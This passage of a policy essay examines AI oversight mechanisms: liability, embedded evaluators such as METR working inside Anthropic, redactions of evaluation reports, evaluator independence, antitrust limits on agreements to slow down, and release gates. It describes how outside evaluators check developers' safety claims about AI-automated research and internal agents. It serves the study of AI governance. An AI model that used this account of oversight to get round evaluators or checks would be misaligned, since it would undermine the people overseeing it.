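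Amodei wants to keep existing liability alongside new regulation and says that following the regulations shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Companies would then still have an incentive to deal with dangers that the regulations miss. Without that liability, a company could treat the legal minimum as enough.

### Embedded evaluators

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer should have a team of embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this on its own and asked governments to require it of other developers.

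Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Their record is mixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but hadn't made the bank fix them in time, even though they had legal powers that no AI evaluator has.

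METR was examining AI developers before the summer's break-ins. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, of risks from the companies' internal AI agents. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no".

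METR's access then became much deeper. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and internal tools. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team did the work of about two and a half full-time employees at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models.

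METR published two reviews on 5 November. One estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a doubling in the pace of progress. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in its private report, where it put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

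In its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The timing suggests that METR's review had some influence. Even if it had none, METR told the public about a doubt that Anthropic had left out of its public report.

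Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's reviews, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the pace of research (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence.

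Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fair, since publishing research methods could speed up the race that the evaluators are supposed to make safer. But the same information is commercially valuable, and the public can't tell which concern led to a particular redaction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, and supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A government body that could read the full version and overrule unnecessary redactions would be a better permanent solution.

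Evaluators also have to be independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. METR seems to meet this standard easily, and it reports raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. Anthropic's other evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture, which also partners with Anthropic to help clients adopt Claude, so it has more to lose from a critical report than METR does.

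Giving outsiders deep access also creates a security risk. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys earlier in 2026, although the key worked only for public models and METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive. Having evaluators work on company equipment should reduce this risk.

METR can't stop a release or a training run. It is more like the Navy's submarine auditors, who look for erosion, than the three offices that can each keep a submarine in port. Amodei would leave the power to block a model with the government.

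### Agreements to slow down

Coordination could prevent the $40 million loss to rivals that the firm in the example faces. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress, but concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back products, and for good reason. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American car makers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled the case. An agreement between AI companies to slow down could similarly protect them from competition while doing little for safety.

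Good intentions wouldn't necessarily protect the companies in court. A society of professional engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. Companies can still lobby together for a law that slows all of them, as they did when they endorsed the employees' letter in July. Congress could also exempt specific safety agreements from antitrust law, ideally with a regulator checking that the agreements don't fix prices or shut out new competitors.

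Supporters of pacing disagree about what to limit. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei prefers to stop companies from training or deploying more capable models until their safeguards improve, because this rewards them for making their models safer. Regulators can measure computing power more easily than they can judge whether a safeguard is good enough, but a cap would also slow safety research unless the rules exempted it.

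Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Lifland, who would like a longer wait, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

Chinese developers would be outside any American agreement. If companies outside the agreement took half of the business that the firm in the example loses by waiting, the gate would cost the firm $30 million, more than the $20 million it saves. The rule is enough by itself only if outside companies take less than a quarter of that business.

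Amodei proposes slowing down only as far as America's lead allows, while restricting China's access to advanced chips and seeking limited cooperation. Lifland thinks that making advanced AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than that lead, so the United States will probably need a deal with China. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research first, to gain time and show China that it is serious about a deal. A pause might instead persuade China that it could catch up, and verifying that either side was keeping a deal would be hard.

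The two governments have made a small start with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei. It could help each learn from the other's near misses, but it doesn't limit what either can build.

Britain wants to go further in 2027, when it leads the G20, which includes both countries. The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Andy Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Business Quarter reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI law. Shared principles could make national laws easier to coordinate, but 16 companies already promised in Seoul in 2024 to hold back models they couldn't make safe. Another promise would add little unless governments agreed on who would check whether it was kept.

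### Which mechanisms needed an incident

The reviews that lasted longest in the older industries gave an outside organisation a continuing job. The Navy's submarine programme also had regular audits and a customer that refused uncertified work. The table shows which of these features each mechanism could supply and whether people adopted it without waiting for an incident.

| Mechanism | Feature it could supply | Did it need an incident? |
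|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A permanent outside body that can take a model off the market | Not to pass, but the first known information requests followed the break-ins |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A public record of changes to safety rules | No, though neither includes a power to block releases |
| Licensing | Certification before release | Not adopted, despite proposals since at least 2023 |
| Compulsory insurance | Inspectors with a lasting financial motive | Not adopted for AI; boiler insurance followed a disaster, nuclear insurance didn't |
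| Embedded evaluators | Regular audits by outsiders | METR's earlier reviews didn't; employee-like access came after the break-ins |
| Joint pacing | Less commercial pressure to skip a review | Not adopted; Amodei's plan cites the Hugging Face break-in and faster AI progress |

The weaker mechanisms, which mostly make companies disclose information, were introduced without an incident. Evaluators gained deeper access after near misses. Licensing would add the strongest safeguard, a ban on selling a product before it is certified, but no government has yet required licensing for frontier models.

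Elections could provide some of the pressure that disasters provided in other industries. Johnson reports that a backlash against AI helped define the American midterm elections in November 2026, and that the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had promised to make AI regulation a top priority. But many of the voters behind the backlash were angry about data centres and Silicon Valley's political influence, so the laws they want may have little to do with release gates.
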